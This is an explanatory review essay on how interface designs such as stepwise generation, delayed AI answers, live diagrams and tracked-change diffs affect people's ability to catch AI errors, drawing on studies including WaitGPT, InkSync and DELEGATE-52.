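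Before comparing formats in pairs, the researchers ran a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ at all. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for the verdicts, for naming the faulty step and for time. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same statistic to two decimal places. The result also looks wrong for time, where the largest gap between formats was 7 seconds, the standard deviations were around 40 seconds, and no pair differed significantly. The repetition is probably a copy-and-paste error. That wouldn't make the percentages wrong, but it is a reason to rerun the tests from the logged data, especially for stepped text, whose advantages over plain text have p-values of 0.047 and 0.045, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

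### Was it the stepping?

Even if every number is right, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of showing one step at a time. Students with stepped text also had the colours, the summary and the problem beside the solution. Any of these could have produced the gain.

The results for the pseudo-code format suggest that the added colours and summary may have helped students more than the stepping did. This format had the same additions but showed all the steps at once, and students did at least as well with it as with stepped text. If stepping were the main cause, they should have done worse. The comparison isn't clean, since pseudo-code also changes the wording and lists the variables, but it doesn't favour stepping. A direct test would show half the students the steps one at a time and the other half all the steps at once, with the same colours and summary for both groups.

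The results by type of error don't help much either. The formats didn't differ significantly for any of the nine types, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefits generalize across them. That conclusion is too strong, because each student saw only one example of each type. Each comparison therefore rests on about 31 yes-or-no answers per format, and a large difference could easily go undetected. Reliable results for missing steps and contradictions between steps would be particularly useful, because a one-step display might hide those errors.

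The students' opinions didn't exactly match their results. Students with the graph gave the highest ratings for understanding the solution and finding errors, and they did find the most errors. But stepped text was the format students most wanted to use for studying mathematics, although it had the lowest scores of the three interactive formats. Most students rated seeing one step at a time as neutral or positive, including 97% of those with the graph and 82% of those with stepped text.

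The graph's success may not carry over to other material. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 204 people answer reasoning questions with an AI's explanation, shown either as text or as a graph of claims that support or oppose each other. The software made both versions from the same argument. In verbal problems, the graph helped people match their trust to whether the AI was right, but they found it more demanding and less satisfying than text. In visual problems, the graph made their trust less accurate, but they found it more engaging and helpful. For both kinds of problem, people preferred the format that made their trust less accurate, so a designer who relied on a survey of their preferences would have chosen the wrong one.

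### Explanations that arrive a few words at a time

*How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared gradual and immediate display more directly. Seventy participants judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, first alone and then, for most items, again after seeing an AI classifier's verdict. The classifier was wrong on ten of the 25. One version of the screen showed coloured highlights, all at once, on the words that had pushed the classifier towards its verdict. In another, participants clicked to reveal the highlights three at a time, strongest first, up to a total of 24.

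When the classifier was wrong, participants switched to its verdict in 22.1% of judgments with the gradual highlights and 32.9% with the immediate ones. Part of that gap arises because more participants with the gradual highlights happened to agree with the wrong verdict before they saw it, so fewer could switch. Among judgments that began in disagreement, the switching rates were about 35% and 46%. In Yao's statistical model, which allows for differences between people and news items, the estimate favours gradual display, but the result is inconclusive because the uncertainty runs from a large reduction in switching to a modest increase.

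Participants also spent longer on the gradual screen, a median of 7.8 seconds compared with 4.0 seconds on the immediate one. Yao points out that the extra time or the clicking might explain any benefit. An immediate display with an enforced delay would be the right comparison.

With the gradual highlights, participants' confidence rose by 10.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than in any other version, while their accuracy fell from 74.0% to 73.1%. The highlights seem unlikely to raise accuracy at any speed because, by Fok and Weld's argument, they give the reader nothing to verify.

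Other experiments that separated an AI's answer from its explanation found something similar. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation, and let them revise at each stage. Their accuracy improved when they saw the answer. When they saw the explanation, their accuracy levelled off but their confidence rose. The sample is small, but a single final score would not have shown at which stage accuracy stopped improving.

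Shortening the reasoning may not help either. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI in 77.3% of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Participants seem to have taken the presence of reasoning, whatever its length, as a reason to trust the AI.

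### Making people decide first

An interface can also hold back the AI's answer until the user has thought about the question. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates, a mistake anyone could catch by comparing the list with the photograph.

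Some participants had to make a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then revise it. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or got it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation, or had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

The delays reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if it appeared immediately and 48% if it appeared after a delay. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 27% with a delayed one. People with no AI chose correctly on 49% of the same questions, so even with a delay, a wrong suggestion nearly halved the rate of correct answers.

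Across all the questions, people did about equally well with the delay (57% correct) and without it (56%). Since they did better with it when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. That is a good trade if missing an error does more harm than rejecting a good suggestion, as is often the case in medicine.

The three delays didn't differ significantly from one another, so there is no evidence here that committing to an answer works better than simply waiting. The inbox simulation raised the idea of having doctors note their own view before they see a draft. The meal experiment offers some support for this, but a pause might work just as well, and people who do the same task all day could learn to look away until the pause is over.

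Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Their experiment is the source of the finding that people do best with the designs they like least, but that finding needs some qualification. Average ratings of trust and of willingness to use the system were only slightly lower for the delayed designs, and the differences weren't significant.

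The delays also helped some people more than others. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking went from 2% to 11% correct at choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. This is a problem for gentler designs such as the one in *Thinking Twice* (2026), where people solving brain teasers can make a first decision before ChatGPT helps them but don't have to. The researchers made that step optional because they think a nudge should be easy to avoid, but the people most likely to avoid it may be the ones who would otherwise accept the first plausible answer.

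### Evidence before the answer

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) hold back the answer and give the user something to check in the meantime. Their system answers questions about food and health from a database of facts about foods, chemicals and diseases that software extracted from scientific papers. They first watched five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of the retrieved facts beside it. The students tended to read the answer, then look through the tables for entries that matched it. One stopped after checking "a couple of strings of information".

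Before giving an answer, VArify shows the user a short summary of the retrieved evidence and a graph of the facts behind it. To get the answer, she has to tick a box certifying that she has reviewed the summary and checked the graph for errors. She can also open the source passage for a relationship in the graph, correct a search that went wrong, and ask for a new answer.

Six food scientists tried it, with mixed results. One looked for answers in the graph before ticking the box, as the designers had hoped. Another found the delay confusing because the summary didn't seem to address the question, and two sometimes overlooked the box. One participant doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow pigment in turmeric, and followed a provenance link to the source passage, which described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. The link made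 the check quick, but the participant's knowledge of food prompted it, and the same link would have worked in a system that showed the answer first.

Lee and colleagues don't claim that the design improves error detection. They had no comparison group and planted no errors in the second study, and they say a controlled experiment with planted errors should come next. They also warn that the summary, which a language model writes, can omit or distort the evidence, and that a user who trusts it may look less closely at the graph. If a relevant fact is missing from the retrieved evidence and the user doesn't already know it, nothing on the screen will prompt her to look for it.

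## Translations and data analyses that the user steers as they are produced

When students in the arithmetic experiment found an error in step two, the later steps already depended on it. With stepwise generation, the model hasn't written those steps yet, so the user can catch a mistake before later steps depend on it. If she misses it, the model will build the later steps on an error she has approved.

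### A film missing from the chart

Suppose a festival programmer has a spreadsheet of 300 films and asks an AI system for a bar chart of the five with the highest percentage return on their budgets. The analysis takes five steps:

1. Load the spreadsheet.
2. Convert the budgets from text to numbers, assuming that they are all in millions of dollars.
3. Calculate each film's return, which is its revenue minus its budget, divided by its budget.
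4. Sort the films by return.
5. Draw the top five.

The assumption in step two is wrong. Most budgets are written like "45M", but the cheapest films' budgets are written like "800K". One film cost $800,000 and earned $2 million, a return of 150%. The system reads its budget as $800 million, calculates that the film lost nearly all of its money, and puts it near the bottom of the list.

With stepwise generation, the programmer reads the assumption when she has little else to check. If she notices "800K" in the budget column, she corrects one sentence, and the system writes the last three steps using the right numbers.

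The finished chart gives her much less evidence of the error. It shows five films with believable returns, and the film that should be there is missing. To notice the error, she would have to remember that film or wonder why no low-budget film made the list. Then she would have to trace the problem back to the budgets, ask for a correction and check the new chart.

But some mistakes are easier to spot in the finished chart. If the system had assumed that all budgets were in thousands, a film that cost $45 million and took $90 million would have a return of 199,900% instead of 100%. Anyone would notice that bar, but she could easily miss the assumption behind it at step two, especially if the first rows on the screen were low-budget films. People often recognise a bad assumption by its consequences, and with stepwise generation they have to judge it before they can see any. Users who have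 approved every step should therefore still check the chart carefully.

### Translators tried it first

Professional translators were testing interfaces that let them steer a translation as it was produced more than a decade ago. The simplest way for them to use machine translation is post-editing, or correcting a finished machine draft. In interactive translation, the software suggests the next few words, and when the translator types something else, it recalculates the rest of the sentence to fit.

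Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, print a French draft that shows how steering a translation as it is produced could reduce corrections. The English sentence says that disordered thinking may range from "loss of train of thought" to incoherence. The machine began with the singular "Celui-ci peut" where the translator wanted the plural "Ceux-ci peuvent", and it translated "train" literally. The translator had to correct the subject, the verb and the translation of "train". In an interactive system, she would type "Ceux-ci" and the software would probably supply the plural verb, but she would still have to correct the translation of "train".

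Their experiment, though, compared post-editing with translating unaided and didn't test interactive translation. They hired 16 translators for each of three languages (Arabic, French and German) and gave them 27 sentences from English Wikipedia, some with a Google Translate draft and some without. In all three languages, translators were faster with the draft, and online raters ranked their work higher. Translators with the draft also typed and clicked less and spent more of their time pausing.

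Interactive translation therefore had to improve on post-editing, not just on unaided translation. Green and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Philipp Koehn compared unaided translation, post-editing and three kinds of interactive help, using 10 students. Every kind of help improved on unaided translation, but the interactive kinds had no advantage over post-editing.

*Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compared post-editing with interactive translation, using professional translators. Sixteen freelancers translated from French to English and another 16 from English to German. Each used both methods to translate about 3,000 words of software text, drug information and news, slightly more than a normal day's work. Post-editing was faster, but interactive translation produced better translations when the underlying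 machine translation was good. After training on the corrections from interactive translation, the software's output also needed less editing than it did after training on post-edited text.

The gain in quality might have come from the translators fixing more of the machine's errors, from better phrasing, or from the extra time they took. The interface was also only partly stepwise, because it showed a complete draft of the sentence in grey under the original. The draft changed as the translator typed, so she could read ahead, and she could accept all of it with one keystroke.

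Those experiments used older statistical translation systems, which produced much clumsier text than the neural networks that replaced them. According to the trade publication Slator, Knowles, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn were the first to study interactive translation with a neural system. Over half of the professional translators in their study worked faster with interactive translation than with post-editing, and most preferred it. Poor suggestions may therefore explain much of the slowdown in the earlier experiments. *Mixed-initiative natural language translation*, a dissertation on these interfaces, notes that translators widely find post-editing tedious, so the preference is not surprising.

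Translators' speed and preferences don't show whether they let fewer errors through. Kovacs (2020), in *Predictive Translation Memory in the Wild*, a study of the translation company Lilt's own product, argues for interactive translation because machine translation can't guarantee correctness and a human has to ensure it. That is a good reason to have a human check the text, but it doesn't favor interactive translation over post-editing, in which a human also checks the text.

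### Editable steps against a chat window

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) compared stepwise generation with a chat window in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. They first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Responses averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation, and participants lost track of what the AI had assumed. Participants corrected an assumption in 36 of their 301 messages.

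The researchers then built three systems:

- The chat system lists its assumptions, then immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. The user can't edit the assumptions or the code and has to ask for changes in a new message.
- The Stepwise system handles one small goal at a time. It shows its assumptions for that goal, lets the user edit them, writes and runs the code, and only then proposes the next goal.
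- The Phasewise system covers the whole task in three phases. The user edits the assumptions about each column of the data, then a plan in plain English, then the code.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python used all three systems, with two tasks on each and 15 minutes per task. One task, much like the festival programmer's, asked for the five films with the highest percentage return, and the AI failed to clean up the budget column. Every task had two such problems, and the researchers had run each task ten times on every system to make sure that the AI always failed without help. Participants knew they had to find the mistakes. If they said they had finished while a problem remained, the experimenter gave them a hint and they carried on.

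| Result over 36 attempts per system | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed after a premature "finished" | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks not solved in time | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time for solved tasks | 543 seconds | 588 seconds | 658 seconds |

Participants felt significantly more in control with both new systems than with the chat. They also found it easier to verify the results and to step in when the AI was going wrong. But the systems didn't differ significantly in the number of hints or the time taken, and too few tasks went unsolved to compare failure rates.

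The hints are the closest thing here to a measure of missed errors, and they favour the Stepwise system, but the study was too small to draw much from them. If 13 and 8 hints in 36 attempts reflect true rates of 36% and 22%, a study would need about 160 attempts per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that stepwise generation helps, though it does show that users can feel much more in control without a measurable gain in errors caught. Kazemitabaar and colleagues say that future work should measure actual control.

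Even participants' sense of control may not come from the steps, because both new systems also let people edit the code, ask questions about it and run side queries on the data. The chat system had none of these features, and several participants complained that they couldn't fix the code themselves. A chat window with editable code would have been a fairer baseline.

Some participants said the small steps made them think harder. One was forced to consider unusual cases along the way, and another reflected more on each block of code. But a third "felt less need for validation" at the end, having inspected every step. That confidence is reasonable if the inspections were good. If they weren't, the user may skip a final check that would have caught the error, as it might have in the festival example.

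When participants changed an early step, the system regenerated everything below it and discarded the edits they had already made there. Some avoided correcting early steps for this reason, and one worried about having to reread everything after each small change. Stepwise generation works best when the user catches an error the first time she sees it. If she notices the budget problem only at step four, her earlier approvals of the steps after the error mean little, because the system regenerates those steps.

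Four participants also disliked not knowing what the Stepwise system would do next. Users can't easily judge whether a step is right without knowing what it is for. A short outline at the start would help. The Phasewise system's plan is similar, but it gives users more to take in at once.

### Watching the analysis take shape

Users can catch mistakes early only if they watch the output as it is produced. In *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who used ChatGPT for data analysis and found that seven hardly ever opened the code panel while the system was working. Instead, they turned to personal matters or reread earlier messages. Most did inspect the code afterwards, at least when the result was important. One made the process stepwise by telling ChatGPT to ask permission before it wrote and ran anything.

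As the model writes analysis code, WaitGPT runs it piece by piece and draws a diagram that is easier to watch than the code. Each block in the diagram stands for an operation, such as filtering or sorting. Small pictures of the data table move from block to block and grow or shrink with the number of rows. In the researchers' example, a lecturer merges a list of students with a list of their marks and sees the table lose rows. She changes the merge to use student IDs and reruns the analysis from that step, without asking the model to rewrite the whole analysis.

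Unlike stepwise generation, WaitGPT shows each new block without waiting for the user's approval, though she can interrupt at any point. This spares her a lot of clicking, but it also means that the analysis looks the same whether or not she has checked it.

Twelve postgraduates tested it on ten tasks. For each task, six people saw the diagram and six saw only the code with comments, and they had to decide whether the AI's code was free of errors. Six of the ten tasks contained an error. Xie and colleagues report success rates task by task. Converted into counts of correct verdicts and grouped by the kind of error, they come out like this:

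| The AI's code | Correct with the diagram | Correct with code only |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves something out (4 tasks) | 14 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Does something wrongly (2 tasks) | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Has no error (4 tasks) | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

Overall, people caught 24 of 36 errors with the diagram and 21 of 36 without it. The whole difference comes from one task, in which the code sorted numbers as if they were text. Five of six people caught that error with the diagram and two of six without it. The diagram did not help people catch omissions, because it shows only the operations that are in the code. In one task, the code was supposed to find the ten employees with the highest current salaries but did not exclude people on leave. Four of six people caught this with the diagram and five of six without it.

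These counts are very small, and the researchers didn't test them for statistical significance, so they only weakly support the paper's claim that WaitGPT improves error detection. WaitGPT had a much clearer effect on participants' opinions. They found the work less demanding, and 10 of the 12 reported more confidence in the results.

The experiment also leaves out the most important comparison for a live display, between watching the diagram grow and seeing it only once it is complete, because the people without WaitGPT had no diagram. The analyses in the interviews took between half a minute and three minutes, so stopping one early wouldn't have saved much computing time.

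Users have more reason to step in early when agents work for longer, and newer designs try to make that practical. *AdaLens* (2026) presents a long-running analysis as an interactive storyline that the user can monitor and steer. Bai, Huang and Li built BobFlow, which shows an agent's work as a flow of data between operations, because chat makes the intermediate steps hard to inspect. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) deals with the short waits while an agent works. But no known experiment from 2025 or 2026 measures whether people catch more errors in data work by approving an agent's plan or steps than by checking the finished analysis.

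### Ordinary streaming text

Most people see partly finished AI output in a simpler form when they use chatbots, which usually stream their answers by showing each word as the model produces it. As in stepwise generation, the user can read the first words before the later ones exist, but the model doesn't pause for her. She can press a stop button and send a new message.

No known controlled study shows whether streaming helps or hinders people in finding errors. It could help because a reader who sees a wrong assumption in the first sentence can stop the answer before it goes on for a page. But the model sets the pace, and any pace seems likely to cause problems. Suppose the model writes 40 words a second and the reader reads four. A 400-word answer is complete after 10 seconds, when she has read only a tenth of it, so she reads the rest as ordinary finished text. If the model writes more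 slowly than she reads, she has to wait for each word, but never long enough to look anything up.

In the WaitGPT studies, one participant "felt stressed viewing the code stream" but enjoyed watching the diagram, and interviewees mostly looked away while the system worked. The system was writing code, which ChatGPT hid by default, and people may well follow streamed prose more closely.

Related research doesn't settle whether streaming an answer affects how well people catch its errors. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) studies how the length of AI answers affects error detection, but not how the answers appear on screen. Some chatbots also stream the model's reasoning before the answer. An updated version of *Position* (2025), which warns against treating this text as human-like thought, describes an experiment by Palod and colleagues (2026) in which participants couldn't check the solution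 themselves. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw the reasoning, or a summary of it, than when they saw the answer alone. The experiment didn't test how fast the text arrived, so streaming the same reasoning might make the problem better or worse.

Researchers could test directly, and at little expense, whether the way an answer is displayed affects how many errors people catch. They could plant errors in finished answers and show the answers in four ways: all at once, streamed at the model's usual speed, streamed at reading speed, and one sentence at a time at the press of a key. Because the text would be the same each time, any difference in the detection rate would have to come from the display. They would also need to include correct answers, to count false alarms, and record how long people spent on each answer, because a slower display might appear to help only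 by keeping people on the page longer.

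## Edits to documents shown as tracked changes

People often ask AI systems to edit existing documents. A chatbot usually replies with a complete new version, and the user has to work out what changed. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals in the United States, four fifths of whom used chatbots to edit documents. Most merged the chatbot's changes into their own draft by hand, but 17% copied the whole new version.

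A diff marks the differences between two versions of a text, so readers don't have to compare the versions themselves. Word processors show diffs as tracked changes, and programmers review code changes in much the same way.

### How software finds the changes

Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI to make this sentence in a leaflet more formal:

> Patients take 15 mg daily.

It returns:

> Patients should take 50 mg daily.

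Software looks for the fewest word deletions and insertions that turn the old sentence into the new one. Comparing the two sentences position by position doesn't work, because the extra word "should" pushes everything after it one place to the right, so five of the six positions would count as changed.

A program can compare the old and new versions of a sentence by filling in a table. Each cell holds the lowest total penalty for the edits that turn the old sentence, up to the word at the left of its row, into the new sentence, up to the word at the top of its column.

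| | (start) | Patients | should | take | 50 | mg | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Patients | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| take | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| mg | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| daily | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The top row and the left column just count insertions and deletions. For every other cell, if the two words match, the software copies the number diagonally above and to the left. If they don't, it takes the smaller of the numbers above and to the left and adds 1. A step down deletes an old word and a step right inserts a new one. The bottom right cell gives the total cost, 3, and tracing the steps back from there gives the changes: insert "should", delete "15", insert "50". On the screen, with additions in bold, the sentence becomes:

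> Patients **should** take ~~15~~ **50** mg daily.

The same method can compare characters instead of words. To turn 15 into 50 with the fewest edits, a character-level diff strikes out the 1, keeps the 5 and adds a 0. The reader sees three digits, with the middle one unmarked, and could easily mistake the new dose for 150. Longer words can become unreadable. If "daily" became "nightly", the diff would keep the "i" and the "ly" and scatter additions around them. Character-level diffs suit spelling corrections, where the reader only needs to see one inserted letter. For doses, dates and prices, it's safer to mark the whole word or number.

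The alignment is chosen to minimise the number of changed words, regardless of their meaning. Changes to "should" and "50" get the same colour, although the first is a matter of style and an error in the second could poison somebody. If the AI rewrites a whole paragraph, the alignment with the fewest changes may keep stray words like "the" and "of" and mark nearly everything between them, so the reader would do better with the two versions side by side.

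### Edits the user can accept, dismiss or verify

Laban and colleagues built InkSync, a text editor in which the AI can only propose edits. When the user asks for a change, the model (GPT-4 in their studies) returns a list of edits. Each gives the exact words to replace, the replacement, and a flag, which is 1 if the replacement adds new information and 0 if it only corrects or rephrases the original. If the editor can't find the exact words in the document, it discards the edit. Otherwise it shows a word-level diff in place, and the document doesn't change until the user accepts the edit.

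A model that returns a whole new document can accidentally alter any sentence in it, but InkSync's model can alter only the words it has listed. The model is also instructed to keep edits small and to include enough surrounding words for each edit to make sense alone. Users can still lose some of this benefit by pressing "Accept All".

If the flag is 1, the menu shows a warning that the edit contains new, unverified information and adds a "Verify" option to the choices of accepting or dismissing it. Pressing "Verify" makes a language model write search queries, which open in a search engine. The user reads what she finds and can label the edit verified, incorrect or not sure. This saves her from working out what to search for, but it isn't a provenance link, because nobody has established that the search results contain the answer.

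The model that writes the edit also sets the flag, which is a reason to doubt the flag. Laban and colleagues argue that a model may recognise that it has added something even when it can't tell whether the addition is true. To test this, they labelled 100 edits that GPT-4 had flagged and 100 that it hadn't, without seeing the flags. They agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the edits and considered the five disagreements borderline. Even if GPT-4 should have flagged all five, they would be only 5% of the unflagged edits in the sample.

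That's a good result, but the edits came from travel emails, where new information usually means a sight or restaurant that the draft didn't mention. The pharmacist's case is harder. If the model accidentally changes 15 to 50 while making the sentence more formal, it may well label the edit as a rephrasing, since rephrasing was the goal. The flag also covers only added information, so an edit that deletes "do not take with alcohol" would carry no warning, though the diff would still show the deletion.

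InkSync also records which text came from the AI by marking every character inserted when the user accepts an edit. Each time it saves the document, it compares the old and new versions character by character to keep the marks on the right text, even if the user has since typed in the middle of it. Anyone auditing the document later sees the AI's remaining text highlighted, in yellow if the model flagged it as new information and in grey if not, and can verify each passage as the writer could. This view doesn't show what the AI removed, so an auditor would need the revision history to find, for example, a deleted warning.

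### Visible changes, false claims

In the first of two studies, 52 people adapted emails from a fictional travel agency for a particular customer and destination. They had about five minutes per email to correct the language and add suitable suggestions. Each person used three of six interfaces. Two of the six differed mainly in how the AI delivered its suggestions. In one, the chatbot could only reply with text, and in the other it could also make tracked edits in the document. Of the other four, one had no AI, one automatically marked typos and informal phrases, one offered comments and brainstorming on selected passages, and one combined all these features. None of the six had the warnings, the verification or the audit view.

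| Interface | Emails | Language problems left per email | Tailored suggestions per email | Minor factual errors | Major factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 9 | 3 |
| Chat, text replies only | 29 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 6 | 5 |
| Chat with tracked edits | 30 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Automatic markers | 32 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Comments and brainstorming | 32 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 8 | 5 |
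| All tools together | 35 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 8 | 3 |

The researchers found 53 minor and 22 major factual errors in the 192 emails. They report these as 28% and 12% of emails, which is exact only if no email had two errors of the same severity. One email suggested swimming at Iguazu Falls, where swimming is forbidden, and another suggested that a retired customer with limited mobility go cycling. The true totals are probably higher, because the researchers checked only errors that GPT-4 had flagged.

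Showing the AI's changes as tracked edits didn't keep false claims out. People who had tracked edits left 20 factual errors in 30 emails, while people with the text-only chat left 11 in 29. The first group also added more suggestions, which may explain part of the gap, and the counts are small. Still, these results give no sign that a diff helps people notice that a new sentence is untrue. There is little reason to expect it to, because a diff can show that a claim about swimming at Iguazu Falls is new, but the reader needs to know something about the falls to recognize that the claim is false.

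The diff had clearer effects on convenience. Participants rated how easy the suggestions were to integrate at 4.3 out of 5 for the chat with tracked edits and 3.2 for the text-only chat. They also worked faster with tracked edits. With the text-only chat they edited more slowly than with no AI, probably because they had to copy suggestions across by hand. Their average rating for feeling in control was 4.3 both with tracked edits and with no AI, and 3.9 with the text-only chat. The quality of the emails didn't differ significantly between the two chats, either in language problems or in the number of tailored suggestions.

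### Checking before accepting, and again at the end

The second study tested the warnings and the verification. Thirty-five people, recruited through the same survey and by referral, did three tasks of about five minutes each. They adapted one email using the chat with tracked edits but no help with checking, and another with the warnings and the Verify button added. Then they audited an email from one of the two tasks. The researchers chose Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia as the destinations so that American participants would have to rely on the AI.

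To make sure there were errors to find, the software secretly alternated between giving the model its normal instructions and telling it to insert subtle factual errors. As a result, about half of the suggested edits were wrong.

| Average per session | No help with checking | Warnings and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
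| Verifications started | 0 | 2.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

Verification produced a statistically significant drop in the number of inaccurate edits that participants accepted, from 2.3 to 1.7, or about 26%. The paper's introduction overstates this reduction as 44%. That figure is the share of inaccurate edits that participants kept out when they had a warning and a button for checking, so they still let more than half into their emails.

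Users had little time to do better. A verification took 44 seconds on average, so checking all six or so suggestions would have taken four and a half of the five minutes, and they checked about two. They accepted 0.6 fewer false edits than in the session without help, which works out to roughly two and a half minutes of verification for each additional error avoided. If one suggestion in twenty were wrong instead of one in two, and users checked just as indiscriminately, avoiding each error would take about 25 minutes. Spending that long would be worthwhile to avoid a wrong dose but not a wrong restaurant.

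Task order may also weaken the comparison. The paper describes a fixed sequence, so by the second email participants had already spent a session with an unreliable AI and may have grown warier. Laban and colleagues also don't report how many accurate edits participants rejected, so some of the improvement could be due to general suspicion.

Participants prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits in emails that were edited with verification and then audited, the highest rate in the study. Without verification or an audit, the rate was 23.4%. If the audited emails were typical, the writers kept out 43.5% of the inaccurate edits and the auditors found about half of the rest.

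Rereading a finished document, with nothing else to do, evidently reveals errors that people miss while writing. But every auditor had the highlighting, so the study can't separate its effect from the effect of rereading the email for five minutes with instructions to look for mistakes. It would have been easy to give half of the auditors the same email in plain black text.

### Twenty edits without looking

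InkSync's users saw every change, but many people hand over a file, get a new one back and carry on without seeing everything that changed. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured what could happen to a document after a long series of such handovers. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and computer code.

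In a test like this, it is hard to know what the right output would be. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using edits that can be reversed. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. Any difference between the merged ledger and the original is a mistake by the model. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for 20 interactions in total, with each starting from the output of the previous one.

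Each kind of document had its own scoring program. The one for recipes bases 40% of the score on ingredients, 40% on steps and 20% on tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't. The original documents contained 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model also received several related files that it didn't need.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one sharp drop |
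|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best of the 19 models lost an average of 25% of the documents' content over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Results varied a lot by document type. Seventeen models kept Python code almost intact, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met the researchers' 98% standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

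The 25% is the average loss of score, though IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reported it as the best models corrupting data about a quarter of the time. The losses were very uneven. Sharp drops, which in the table are losses of at least 10 points in a single round trip, account for about 80% of the total damage. Nearly half of GPT 5.4's runs had no sharp drops.

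That pattern makes the damage hard for a user to notice. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a sharp drop in the first round trip, and 38.1% had one by the tenth. A user who carefully compared only the first result with her original would usually find nothing wrong, and she would miss any drop that came later.

The better models also make errors that are less obvious. Weaker models mostly lost content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors into it. Shanti Greene, an AI executive whom IT Brew interviewed, suggested saving the output at every stage and checking the word count of documents that shouldn't change. A word count would reveal a missing page, but not a 15 that had been changed to 50.

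DELEGATE-52 had no human participants, so it didn't measure how many of these errors people would have found with a diff. A diff would have been hard to use for some of the tasks. When a model splits a ledger into ten files, every line moves, and an ordinary diff shows each moved line as one deletion and one insertion, so an entry with a wrong amount looks like all the others. Laban and colleagues found that GPT 5.2 did worse on tasks that reorganise the whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, than on local changes. Diffs may therefore help users least with the edits where the model is most likely to make mistakes.

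In a long series of edits, what a diff shows also depends on which earlier version it uses for comparison. If the fourth edit wrongly changes a dose from 15 to 50, a diff between the third and fourth versions shows the change, but a diff between the fourth and fifth doesn't, because both contain the wrong dose. A user who overlooks the change in the first of these diffs will see it marked again only if she has kept the original and compares the final version with it.

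Laban and colleagues tested whether four GPT models would do less damage if they could edit the file with software tools instead of writing it out again. With tools to read files, write files and run code, all four did slightly worse, and GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models still often wrote files out again, and the researchers say their set-up was basic, so a better one might help. Document length made a bigger difference. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4 with documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of 10,000.

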